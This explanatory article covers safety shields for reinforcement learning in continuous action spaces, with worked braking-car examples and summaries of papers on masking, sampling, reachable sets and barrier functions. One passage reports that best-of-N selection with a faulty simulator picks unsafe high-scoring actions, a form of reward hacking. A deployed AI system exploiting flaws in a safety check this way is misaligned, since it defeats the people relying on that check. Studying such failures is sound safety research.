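# Shielding reinforcement learning in continuous action spaces: why methods built for discrete actions are hard to transfer

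## What a shield does, and which steps depend on a finite list of actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives a description of the current situation (the state), chooses an action, and gets back a number (the reward) that rates the outcome. Over many repetitions it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The result is a policy, which is a rule that assigns to each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network.

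Learning by trial and error is a problem where a wrong action can do damage, because the agent will try some harmful actions. Engineers can subtract reward for dangerous actions, but this only makes such actions rarer. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent that has stopped exploring and always takes the action it rates best is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe ones.

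A shield is a runtime component between the policy and the system. It checks each action the policy proposes and changes the unsafe ones. It can operate both during and after training, and it needs access only to the state and the proposed action, not to the policy's inner workings.

Much of the theory of shields was developed for discrete actions, meaning a finite list such as "north, east, south, west" or "valve open, valve closed". In many machines, however, an action is a real number, such as a motor torque, an acceleration or a steering angle, and there are infinitely many values between any two. The idea of a shield carries over to these machines fairly easily, but several of the procedures that make a discrete shield work do not. The easiest way to see which ones is to build a discrete shield first.

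### The safety check

Every shield contains a safety check, a function that determines whether an action is verified safe in a given state. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as φ(s, a), which equals 1 if action a is verified safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The check may reject a harmless action because its verification method is coarse, but it must never accept a harmful one. The safe action set consists of all actions that the check accepts in the current state.

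An action can make a later failure unavoidable even if nothing goes wrong immediately, so the check has to cover more than the next time step. One common method is to compute a control invariant set in advance. From every state in this set, at least one action keeps the system in the set. The check then accepts an action only if every possible next state is in the set.

For example, a car travels at 10 m/s towards a wall 14 m away. Every 0.5 s, its controller chooses an acceleration a and holds it until the next choice. The brakes can decelerate the car at up to 5 m/s². An acceleration is safe if, after the controller has held it for 0.5 s, the car can still stop before the wall by braking fully. The states from which the car can stop in time form a control invariant set, because full braking keeps the car in that set.

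After half a second the speed is 10 + 0.5a. The car has covered 10 × 0.5 + ½ × a × 0.5² metres, which is 5 + 0.125a, so 9 − 0.125a metres remain. A car at speed v that brakes at 5 m/s² needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop. The action is therefore safe if

(10 + 0.5a)² / 10 ≤ 9 − 0.125a.

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a² + 45a + 40 ≤ 0, which holds for a between about −44.09 and −0.91. The brake limit is −5 m/s², so the safe action set in this state runs from −5 to about −0.91 m/s², which makes coasting and very gentle braking unsafe.

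Now suppose that the controller can choose from only four accelerations. The shield can check each one instead of solving a quadratic.

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after 0.5 s (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Safety check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 7.50 | 9.63 | 5.63 | 1 |
| −2.5 | 8.75 | 9.31 | 7.66 | 1 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 | 0 |
| +2.5 | 11.25 | 8.69 | 12.66 | 0 |

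### Masking and rescaling

An action mask is a restriction that lets the policy choose only from the safe action set in the first place. For a finite list it is a row of ones and zeros, here 1, 1, 0, 0. Say the policy gives the four accelerations, in the order of the table, the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The mask sets the last two to zero. What remains adds up to only 0.3, so the shield divides each surviving probability by 0.3 and gets one third for full braking and two thirds for moderate braking. In general the masked policy is

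π_safe(a | s) = φ(s, a) × π(a | s) / (sum of π(b | s) over all safe actions b).

The division does not change the ratios between the probabilities of the safe actions. The unshielded policy chooses moderate braking twice as often as full braking, and so does the masked policy.

In software, the mask usually acts one step earlier. The neural network produces a score, or logit, for each action, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the standard method, which replaces the logit of each forbidden action with a huge negative number, such as −10⁸, before the softmax. In the paper's example, four actions have equal logits and therefore probabilities of 0.25 each. Masking the third action changes the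 probabilities to 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33.

They also proved that the policy can keep learning with such a mask. They studied policy gradient algorithms, which adjust the network in the direction that raises expected reward. This requires the action probabilities to depend smoothly on the network's parameters. In a given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the usual update is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy, with a gradient of zero for the forbidden action's logit.

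The practical benefit can be large. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game, where most commands are invalid because they address an empty square. On the largest map, a randomly chosen square had a 0.0034 probability of holding a unit that could take commands. Agents with a mask reached an average return of 40 on every map size, while agents that instead received a penalty for invalid commands never averaged more than 1 on the three larger maps. Removing the mask after training reduced the return on the largest map to about 17, which suggests that a policy trained with a mask may continue to depend on it. The game's rules specify which commands are valid, but no such rules specify which accelerations are safe for a car, so the safety check has to determine them.

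If no action is safe, the sum in the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) handles this case with a default policy that takes over whenever the shield rejects every action. For the car, the default could be to brake fully. This is only a best effort, because none of the available actions passed the check.

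It is better to build the shield so that it has a safe action to offer in every situation it can meet, a property called realizability. The braking car's shield has this property if the car starts in a state from which it can stop, because full braking then always passes the check. Realizability depends on the list of actions as well as on the physics. If a designer removed full braking (−5) from the list, the check would still approve actions on the basis that an emergency stop could follow, even though the controller could no longer perform one.

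### Computing the shield in advance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which brought this design into reinforcement learning, computes the whole shield before learning starts instead of calculating a stopping distance at each step. It builds the shield from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". The abstraction is a coarse model with finitely many states.

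The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. An algorithm turns the specification and the abstraction into a game between two players. The environment picks how the water level changes, the controller picks "open" or "closed", and the controller loses if the specification is violated.

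The algorithm solves the game by finding every state from which the environment can force a loss. The remaining states form the winning region, which plays the same role as a control invariant set. The shield then permits exactly the actions that keep the system in the winning region whatever the environment does. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the shield stops the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve could not close for three seconds, during which the maximum inflow would add 6 litres and the outflow might be zero.

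Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield in one of two positions. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, which amounts to masking. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. In the post-posed version, the agent can submit a ranking of several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action, or a safe action from outside the ranking if every ranked action is unsafe. If the braking car ranks its accelerations by probability (0, +2.5, −2.5, −5), the shield rejects the first two and executes −2.5.

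The ranking also helped learning. In one grid world, a robot had to visit marked regions while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. Only the version that submitted three ranked actions to the shield and received no penalty for corrections found the optimal path.

In one of their experiments, a simulated car drives around a block in a 480 by 480 pixel area, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees towards a commanded heading. The motion looks continuous, but the network has just eight outputs, one for each possible commanded heading, and the shield's only input is which side of the car has a wall less than 60 pixels away. Synthesising the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, whereas the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. This is good evidence that a coarse shield can be enough for a simple task, but weaker evidence about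 real-valued actions, because the designers had already reduced the actions to eight headings before applying the shield.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. Könighofer and colleagues stress that if the model misses something relevant to safety, the shield cannot protect against it. In the braking-car example, if rain halves the available braking and the model doesn't account for it, the car needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s, and every acceleration in the "safe" set leads to a collision with the wall.

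Discrete shields are still under active development. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TEMPESTPY, a software library that connects shield synthesis to the standard Python tools for reinforcement learning. Before training, the library computes the risk of each action in each state, defined as the probability of eventually violating the specification if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It stores these values and compares them with a threshold that the user sets. At each step, the agent receives a mask of permitted actions. If no action meets the threshold, the mask permits the least risky ones. In a test on a slippery grid, agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 fell into lava a small number of times, while the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training. The developers acknowledge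 that the library only works for small state spaces because it enumerates every state.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that most shields assume the transition probabilities are known. The method estimates from samples a set of probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence, then constructs a shield against the worst case in that set. The shield limits the probabilities with which the agent may mix its actions and tracks how much risk of violation the agent may still take. The construction assumes finitely many states and actions, so applying it to an infinite system requires a finite abstraction.

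The methods in both papers make discrete shields more usable but still require a finite model. Könighofer and colleagues also base their overview on finite states and treat continuous states and actions as an extension that makes shields harder to compute.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues classify the many methods researchers have proposed for changing an unsafe action. A second example helps show how these methods differ. A vehicle can steer at any angle from −30° (left) to 30° (right), and there is an obstacle straight ahead. Any angle within 10° of straight leads to a collision, so the safe action set has two separate pieces, one from −30° to −10° and the other from 10° to 30°. Suppose the policy proposes 4°.

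Action replacement swaps the unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it. The shield may draw an angle at random from the safe action set, such as −25°. Or it may use a fallback action, such as braking, from a controller already known to keep the system safe. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a fallback is the only feasible form of replacement when there is no time to compute the full safe action set.

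Action projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe action, which is 10° here. In the braking example, a proposal of +1 m/s² becomes about −0.91 m/s². The method needs a measure of distance between actions, which is easier to define for continuous actions than for discrete ones. The distance between two steering angles is easy to define, but it is hard to say whether the discrete action "attack" is closer to "harvest" or to "move".

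With action masking, the policy can choose only from the two safe pieces, so it never proposes 4°. When Krasowski and colleagues surveyed the field, every earlier masking method they found was for discrete actions. They proposed a first version for continuous actions and wrote that the two kinds of masking are "not easily transferable into each other". A discrete mask can be built by running the safety check on every action and keeping those that pass, whereas a continuous mask needs a description of the entire safe action set in a form that the policy can sample from.

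### What the finite list was doing

A discrete shield relies on its list of actions to test every action, rescale probabilities by a sum, pick a ranked alternative, and look up answers computed in advance. All four operations change when actions are real numbers.

A shield cannot test every action in a continuous action space, so it must either check only the action that the policy proposes or describe the set of safe actions geometrically. In the braking car example, a quadratic equation described this set exactly. Testing a sample of actions is not enough, because an action between two safe samples can be unsafe. In the steering example, −20° and 20° are both safe, but 0° hits the obstacle.

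In a continuous action space, the shield rescales by an integral instead of a sum. A continuous policy assigns a probability density to actions, so any single acceleration has probability zero, and the probability of a region is the integral of the density over it. For example, if a policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s², the probability that a draw falls in the safe set from −5 to −0.91 m/s² is about 0.18. The shield would therefore multiply the density inside the set by about 5.5 and set it to zero elsewhere. With one action variable and one interval, a standard function gives the integral. With several joint torques and an irregularly shaped safe set, the integral generally has no simple formula and must be approximated numerically.

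In a continuous action space, a shield cannot find a safe alternative by working down the policy's ranking of actions, so it has to construct one by another method, such as projection, sampling or a fallback. The policy's density still ranks the actions, but if the top-ranked acceleration is 0 and is unsafe, the values ranked just below it are almost identical and just as unsafe. A shield that tried them in order would never get past the unsafe values.

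Looking up precomputed answers fails because the table would need infinitely many entries. Shperberg and colleagues' shield stores each catastrophic pair of state and action in a database so that no agent repeats the mistake. They note that such a table would not work in a continuous environment, where the chance of returning to exactly the same state is effectively zero. Continuous actions cause the same problem, since a table that lists −0.9 m/s² as a mistake has no entry for −0.9001. Without a table, the shield must either calculate its answer while the system is running, within the half-second that the braking car allows, or store a function that covers whole regions of states and actions. The alternative is to keep the table and divide the range of actions into a finite list, such as the eight headings used for the simulated car.

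## Deciding whether to turn continuous actions into a finite list

The most direct way to shield a continuous action is to make it discrete. A designer picks a finite set of levels for each action variable, lists every combination of levels, and applies a discrete shield to the list. The shield can then use all its usual operations. This works well for the braking car, where levels 0.1 m/s² apart between −5 and +2.5 m/s² give 76 accelerations. A computer can check all of them long before the next decision, half a second later.

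### How fast the list grows

When an action has several variables, the length of the list is the product of their numbers of levels. For a robot arm with seven joints and 11 levels per joint, the list has 11⁷ = 19,487,171 actions, and at one microsecond per check the shield needs about 19 seconds to test them all. If the arm needs ten commands per second, there is time for only 100,000 checks per command, which allows at most five levels per joint (5⁷ = 78,125).

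Faster hardware has limited benefit. A processor that runs a thousand checks at once would get through the 11-level list in about 0.02 seconds. But halving the spacing between levels gives 21 levels per joint and 1.8 billion actions, which would take the same processor 1.8 seconds to check.

The policy network has a similar problem, since a standard discrete policy has one output per action. Designers can avoid this by giving each joint its own group of outputs, so that the network needs only 7 × 11 = 77 outputs. Shielding each joint separately, with its own short mask, works only if the safety of one joint's command does not depend on the other joints' commands. In an arm it usually does, because the position of the hand depends on all the joint angles.

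For example, two motors might share a 10-ampere power supply, with each motor able to draw 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 amperes. Of the 36 combinations, 21 stay within the limit. If each motor's mask permits every value that is safe with at least one choice for the other motor, the masks permit all 36 combinations, including 10 amperes for both. If the masks must rule out every unsafe combination, the most permissive option caps one motor at 4 amperes and the other at 6. That keeps only 12 of the 21 safe combinations, and neither motor may draw 8 amperes even when the other is idle.

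### What a coarse grid loses

A coarse grid also makes corrections harsher than necessary. The braking car only needs to decelerate at about 0.91 m/s², but the gentlest safe entry in its list of four is −2.5 m/s², so it brakes almost three times as hard as it has to.

A worse problem arises when the safe action set is thin. Suppose two obstacles leave a gap for steering angles between 3° and 5°. A list in steps of 10° includes 0° and 10°, so the shield finds no safe action although one exists. With one action variable, a grid is certain to contain a safe action only if the safe set includes an interval at least as long as the grid spacing. With several variables, the safe set has to contain a box at least one grid step long in every dimension. Even a large set can fail this condition if it is a thin diagonal band.

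The designer can restore realizability by adding to the list the action that a trusted fallback controller would take in the current state. For the car, this is full braking. The shield then always has a safe action available, and the grid spacing affects only how well the machine performs.

### A grid over states is a different thing

A grid over actions is easily confused with a grid over states. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, study systems that already have a finite set of actions but have real-valued states. They divide the state space into rectangular cells and record, for each cell and action, which cells the system can reach. An algorithm discards the cells that overlap the unsafe region, then repeatedly discards any cell in which every action might lead to a discarded one. The shield permits the same actions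 in all states of a cell.

Brorholt and colleagues give the example of a point that circles the origin at a constant distance, with a disc-shaped obstacle in the middle. If the point starts outside the obstacle, it never hits it. But on a grid of 16 square cells, the algorithm discards every cell, because each contains some point that moves into a cell already discarded. A finer grid could fix this but would take more computation. Brorholt and colleagues instead describe the state by its angle and its distance from the origin. The distance never changes, so no safe cell leads to an unsafe one. In three case studies, similar changes of coordinates reduced the size of the grid, often by several orders of magnitude.

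A coarse state grid makes the safety check too strict, while the problem with a coarse action grid is that the shield has too few actions to offer. Better state coordinates therefore don't help with an arm that has 19 million joint commands. A complete table of answers must cover every combination of state and action. With four state variables at 100 levels each, the arm's table would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries.

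Where both lists are short, a shield can reject unsafe actions and also choose well among the safe ones. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) does this for Dyna-Q, a learning algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated long-term reward of each action in each state and improves it partly through simulated experience. At each step, the shield checks whether the policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If not, it copies the table for all states within reach and simulates many moves from them, correcting every unsafe move as the real shield would. It then updates the copy with the results and uses it to pick an action.

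The action must still pass the safety check before the robot executes it, so the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the simulation. In grid worlds, even a short lookahead could be enough to find the best path. The method needs a table entry for every state and action within reach, and each update searches for the best action in the next state. Storing that table and running that search are feasible with a handful of actions, but not with 19 million.

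### Sampling a few candidates from the policy

A shield can build a short list of actions at every step instead of fixing one in advance. It draws N candidate actions from the policy, runs the safety check on each, and chooses among those that pass. This takes N checks regardless of the number of joints. If the shield chooses at random among the passing candidates, it avoids the integral needed to rescale a probability density, because those candidates already follow the policy's distribution within the safe set.

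The drawback is that all the candidates may be unsafe. If a single draw from the policy is in the safe action set with probability p, then N independent draws are all unsafe with probability (1 − p)^N.

| Candidates (N) | p = 0.18 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 77% | 95% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 21% | 74% |
| 75 | under 0.001% | 2.1% | 47% |

The value 0.18 is for the braking car with a policy centred on coasting. A value of 0.05 is plausible for a robot arm. If each of seven joints independently had a 65% chance of landing in its safe range, all seven would do so with probability 0.65⁷, or about 0.05. The number of joints doesn't appear in the formula, but adding joints can still make the problem worse by lowering p.

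At a failure rate of 2.1% per decision, the shield would have about an 88% chance of finding no safe candidate at least once in 100 decisions. Reducing the rate to one in a million per decision would take 270 candidates at p = 0.05 and about 1,375 at p = 0.01.

The formula assumes a fixed p, but p changes from state to state. It is smallest when the policy is confident about an unsafe action, which is when the shield matters most. If p is zero, adding more candidates does not help.

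### What happened when researchers drew more candidates

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents adapt to a new task by using the history of their own actions and outcomes, without further changes to the network. Each episode has a safety budget, which the agent uses up through costs such as touching an obstacle. The shield draws eight candidate actions from the policy. Four neural networks estimate each candidate's future cost, and the shield compares the highest estimate with the remaining budget. The default, soft version makes over-budget candidates less likely to be chosen. The hard version removes them, or takes the candidate with the lowest predicted cost if all eight are over budget. They describe the hard version as a filter on the sampled candidates, "not a truncation of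 the full continuous policy density".

The shield often helped. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, average cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34 and return rose from about 248 to 324, compared with a strong method without such a shield. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but return also fell, from about 253 to 154. Because the cost estimates are learned, passing the check predicts safety but does not prove it. Kwon and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for the whole system.

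Varying the number of candidate actions from 4 to 32 made little difference in two navigation tasks. In the two running tasks, larger candidate sets under the hard filter consistently raised both return and cost. The paper attributes this stronger effect to the running tasks' larger number of action variables, which makes good safe actions harder to find in a small sample.

Their most revealing measurement is how often at least one candidate passed the check while some budget remained. For HalfCheetah, the share was 78.5% with one candidate, 79.7% with four and 79.5% with sixteen. If each candidate had passed independently with a probability of 0.785, at least one of four would have passed in 99.8% of decisions. Probably, nearly every candidate passes in about four-fifths of the states and almost none passes in the rest. It is unclear whether those remaining states really have no safe action.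 HalfCheetah is also the task with the largest prediction errors, so the check may be rejecting safe actions.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, found a different pattern. They drew up to 75 candidates at a time from a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Each candidate was a short sequence of commands. A physics simulator predicted each candidate's result and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot executed the one with the highest total. They tested this method on 60 simulated manipulation tasks, first with an accurate simulator and then with deliberate errors in it.

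To study safety separately, they took saved decisions from 40 of the tasks and considered only candidates that the simulator predicted to be safe. The predicted object positions had random errors of about 10 cm. With 5 candidates, 268 decisions had none that looked safe. This number fell to 68 with 10 candidates, 3 with 30, and zero with 50 or 75, so drawing more candidates filled the gaps here, unlike on HalfCheetah.

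However, when the shield picked the candidate with the best progress score among those that looked safe, the number of decisions with an action that was actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Some of the increase may come from decisions that previously had no candidate to choose from. But a larger set is also more likely to contain an unsafe candidate that passes the check. If the check wrongly accepts 1% of candidates, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 5% with 5 candidates and 53% with 75. Choosing randomly among the accepted candidates limits this problem, because the expected share of mistakes among them doesn't grow with N. Always choosing the highest score offers no such protection, since an unsafe shortcut may score better than a careful movement.

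The results for whole tasks fit this account. With an accurate simulator, going from 1 candidate to 75 reduced the share of episodes with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty simulators, the share only fell to 9.1% on average, and in some groups of tasks violations increased again with many candidates. In tasks near a simulated human hand, where the simulated arm responded too strongly, violations rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75. Khattar and colleagues selected that group after seeing the results, so the result shows that violations can increase again, but not how often this happens. If a check never accepts a harmful action, extra candidates only add time.

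Even a correct check does not ensure that the candidates include a useful action. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, call an action a safe dead end if it passes the check for the next move but leaves the policy with no chance of finishing the task safely. Their method, feasible-future decoding, works on robot policies that choose from a finite list of moves. It normally keeps the policy's choice, but in some situations, such as when the robot is about to repeat a move that has just failed or led to a collision, it compares that choice with the 12 most likely moves. It ranks them by their probability under the policy, their predicted safety margin, and a rough estimate of whether they keep a route to the goal open.

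Their analysis defines the coverage loss of a short list as the gap in value between the best workable action overall and the best workable action among the candidates. Better ranking cannot recover this loss. In six simulated settings, the method reduced average safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, with success rates within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified policy. A simpler method that considered only likelihood and the immediate safety margin reduced safety cost further in every setting, but it completed 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points fewer tasks. Part of its low safety cost came from episodes that ended early.

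### Robot models that produce actions as tokens

Some robot models generate an action as a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, the way a language model generates a sentence. These models can use a discrete mask because they compute a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call masking tokens this way constrained decoding. If each of seven joints has 256 levels, there are about 7 × 10¹⁶ combinations, but the model chooses among only 256 tokens at a time.

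Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, apply the idea to models that choose from a finite set of moves. The designer writes a rule in temporal logic, such as "reach a charger within 60 time steps". For each move, the method simulates the move followed by a backup policy built to satisfy the rule. The move scores 1 if the simulated path satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. The method then looks for the distribution with an average score of 1 that is closest to the model's own in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The average can only be 1 if every move with a score of 0 has probability zero, and the closest such distribution is the ordinary mask with rescaling. By this measure, masking is therefore the smallest change to the policy that rules out every move with a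 score of 0.

The guarantee holds if the designer knows the robot's dynamics and they contain no randomness. Yüksel and Aksaray contrast their method with the earlier SafeDec, which predicts only the next state and so can enforce rules about what must always hold, but not deadlines or sequences of tasks. Even for a rule such as "never hit the wall", a one-step prediction is enough only if the rule describes a control invariant set, as the braking car's stopping-distance rule does.

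With joint-by-joint tokens, the mask for each joint can depend on the tokens already chosen. If the first motor's token is 6 amperes, the mask for the second can permit 0, 2 and 4. This keeps all 21 safe combinations, which two independent masks would not. But the mask for the first token must exclude any value that leaves no safe choice for the rest. For a limit on a sum, a running total is enough to check this. For a collision between an arm and a table, the shield would have to determine whether any setting of the remaining joints avoids the table, which again requires information about the whole safe action set.

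Masking token by token can also distort the policy. Suppose the model gives the first motor 0 or 10 amperes with equal probability. If the first motor gets 0, every choice for the second motor is safe. If it gets 10, the only safe choice for the second motor is 0, to which the model assigns a probability of 2%. A mask on complete actions would reduce the probability of starting with 10 amperes to about 2%, whereas a token-by-token mask leaves it at 50%.

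Ctrl-G, a decoding method for language models, handles both issues by looking ahead. It gives zero probability to any token without a valid completion and favours tokens that lead to likely valid completions. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) brings this method to robot planning, where the output is a list of symbolic steps. The guarantee covers the constraints the designer has encoded for the plan, but not the motor torques that carry out each step. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that, across the whole approach, the guarantee holds only for the encoded constraint and at the interface where the mask acts. Since Yüksel and Aksaray mask whole moves and *Meta-Ctrl* works on symbolic plans, neither result shows how well a mask would work on joint-by-joint motor commands.

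### When a finite list is the right choice

Turning actions into a finite list is usually the right choice for a machine with one or two action variables. Two variables with 101 levels each give 10,201 actions, which take about 10 milliseconds to check at one microsecond each. A third variable at the same resolution raises this to about a second. A list also makes sense if the hardware has only a few settings, or if the policy chooses among manoeuvres such as "change lane" and "stop" while a conventional controller handles the motors. In all these cases, the designer should include the fallback action in the list and confirm that the machine can tolerate the lost precision.

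With more action variables, sampling candidates is a reasonable compromise if the check never accepts a harmful action, the policy usually proposes some safe ones, and a fallback takes over when no candidate passes. A robot arm that has to make precise, coordinated movements close to the edge of its safe action set often won't meet the second condition, so its shield has to work with the continuous set directly.

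## Checking a proposed action and proving that a safe one always exists

When there are only a few actions, the shield can check each one for safety, and those that pass make up the whole safe action set. If the designer repeats this for every state and at least one action always passes, the result also proves that the shield always has a safe action available. When actions are real numbers, checking a proposed action, finding the whole safe set, and proving that a safe action always exists become three separate tasks, and a method that does one of them well may not do the others at all.

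A single test gives the shield little information about which accelerations are safe. When the braking car is moving at 10 m/s and is 14 m from the wall, for example, the check rejects coasting. From that rejection alone, the shield cannot determine that the safe accelerations end at about −0.91 m/s², or even whether the car should brake or speed up. Because full braking is known to be safe, the shield can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range between full braking and coasting. It tests −2.5, then −1.25, then −0.625 and so on, and after ten tests it has located the limit to within 0.005 m/s².

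This search works well because the car has one action variable, whose safe values form a single interval. With seven joints, the shield can still search along the straight line from the proposed action to a known safe one, but the safe action it finds may be much farther from the proposed one than necessary. The shield can search better if the check returns more than yes or no.

### Reachable sets

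In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues check an action by computing every state the system could reach at the next time step and testing whether all of them lie in a control invariant set. They describe this set by the linear inequalities Cs ≤ q, where s is the state, written as a column of numbers. Each row of the matrix C, together with the matching entry of q, defines a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary).

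They describe the reachable states as a zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat sides that consists of all points c + Gβ. The centre c is the predicted next state. Each column of G, called a generator, is a direction and distance by which some uncertainty can push the state, and the entries of β range from −1 to 1. The action is safe if

Cc + |CG|**1** ≤ q.

The term Cc gives the position of the predicted state relative to each boundary. The bars replace every entry of the matrix CG with its absolute value, and **1** is a column of ones, so |CG|**1** adds up each row. Each sum is the furthest that all the uncertainties together can push the state towards the corresponding boundary. The shield therefore doesn't need to list the corners of the zonotope.

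For the car, let d be the distance to the wall and v the speed. The exact set of states from which it can stop has a curved edge, v²/10 ≤ d, so the designer needs a straight-edged set inside it. One option is to allow speeds from 0 to 10 m/s and require d ≥ 2v, or −d + 2v ≤ 0. Suppose the actual acceleration can differ from the command by up to 0.4 m/s². After half a second, this changes the speed by up to 0.2 m/s and the distance by up to 0.05 m in the opposite direction. Full braking keeps the car in the set despite this error.

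Now the car is 24 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the policy proposes −1 m/s². The predicted next state is 19.125 m and 9.5 m/s, so Cc = −19.125 + 19 = −0.125. The uncertainty adds 0.05 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.45. The total, 0.325, is above zero, so the shield rejects the action. A proposal of −2 m/s² gives −1.25 + 0.45 = −0.8 and passes.

The same inequality can describe the whole safe action set. In this example the predicted state depends linearly on the acceleration a, and the condition becomes 1 + 1.125a + 0.45 ≤ 0, or a ≤ −1.29. With several action variables, each row of C gives one flat boundary in the action space, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary is one in which an unsafe action can be corrected. For a nonlinear system, the designer first has to approximate the dynamics with linear ones and treat the approximation error as additional uncertainty.

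The straight edges make the shield more cautious than necessary. In the example, it blocks the car from coasting at 24 m, even though after half a second of coasting the car would have nearly 19 m left and would need only about 11 m to stop with the weakest possible braking. More inequalities would follow the curved edge more closely.

The model must be conformant, meaning it covers everything the real system can do, but it may be much simpler. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation needed to find reachable sets grows only polynomially with the number of state variables for most ways of representing the sets. Describing the control invariant set is harder. Their algorithm produces it as a zonotope, which they convert into half-spaces. A zonotope with p generators in n dimensions can have up to 2 × C(p, n − 1) faces, where C(p, n − 1) is the number of ways to choose n − 1 items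 from p. This limit is about 31,000 faces for 20 generators in six dimensions, which a processor can test quickly, but about 4.6 billion for 40 generators in 12 dimensions. Krasowski and colleagues tested a pendulum with two state variables and a drone model with six, and they describe the conversion as too computationally demanding for higher-dimensional systems.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h assigns each state a number that is zero or positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. The shield limits how fast h may fall. For the car, a suitable function is h = d − v²/10, the distance that would be left if the car braked fully from now on. At a distance of 14 m and a speed of 10 m/s, h is 4 m.

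The method assumes that the state changes at the rate m(s) + b(s)a, where m(s) is the change that happens without any action and b(s) is the effect of the action. In its usual form, the condition is

∇h(s) · (m(s) + b(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s)).

The gradient ∇h(s) measures how h responds to each state variable, so the left side is the rate at which h changes. α is increasing, with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ. h may fall quickly far from the boundary, but the permitted rate of decrease approaches zero as h does, so h never becomes negative.

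For the car, the distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate a. The condition becomes −v − (v/5)a ≥ −γh, or a ≤ −5 + 5γh/v. With h = 4 and v = 10, the upper limit on a is −5 + 2γ, so the car must brake at 3 m/s² or more if γ is 1, but only at 1 m/s² or more if γ is 2.

A larger γ gives the policy more freedom but can leave the car too little room to stop. With γ = 3, the condition permits an acceleration of +1 m/s². If the controller holds that acceleration for half a second, the car has 8.9 m left and needs 11 m to stop. The guarantee assumes that the shield enforces the condition at every instant, but this controller acts only twice a second. The designer has to add a margin for the time between decisions or use a version of the condition written for discrete time steps.

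The dynamics must be control-affine, which means linear in the action, although they can depend on the state in any smooth way. The condition is then a linear inequality in a, so the permitted actions form a half-space. Finding the closest permitted action is a standard optimisation problem, covered in the next section. If the dynamics depended on the square of the action, for example, the boundary would curve and the closest permitted action would be harder to find. At runtime the shield only has to evaluate a gradient and an inequality. If the dynamics are uncertain, the designer can add a bounded disturbance and require the condition to hold in the worst case.

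Finding h is the difficult step. The distance d doesn't work, because its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the condition would put no limit on the action. h must also account for how hard the vehicle can brake. With h = d − v²/10, full braking always satisfies the condition, because it makes the left side zero. On a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s² of braking, the left side is at best −v/2, and close to the boundary no available action satisfies the condition. Krasowski and colleagues note that moving obstacles make h especially hard to find, and that the computation needed to construct it automatically can grow exponentially with the size of the system.

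### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes such a function, so the designer does not have to guess one. It treats safety as a game in which the controller maximizes the system's smallest distance from the unsafe region over time and the disturbance minimizes it. The value of each state is that smallest distance if both sides play optimally. The controller can keep the system safe if it starts from any state with a positive value. For the car without disturbances, the value is d − v²/10, the same as the barrier function.

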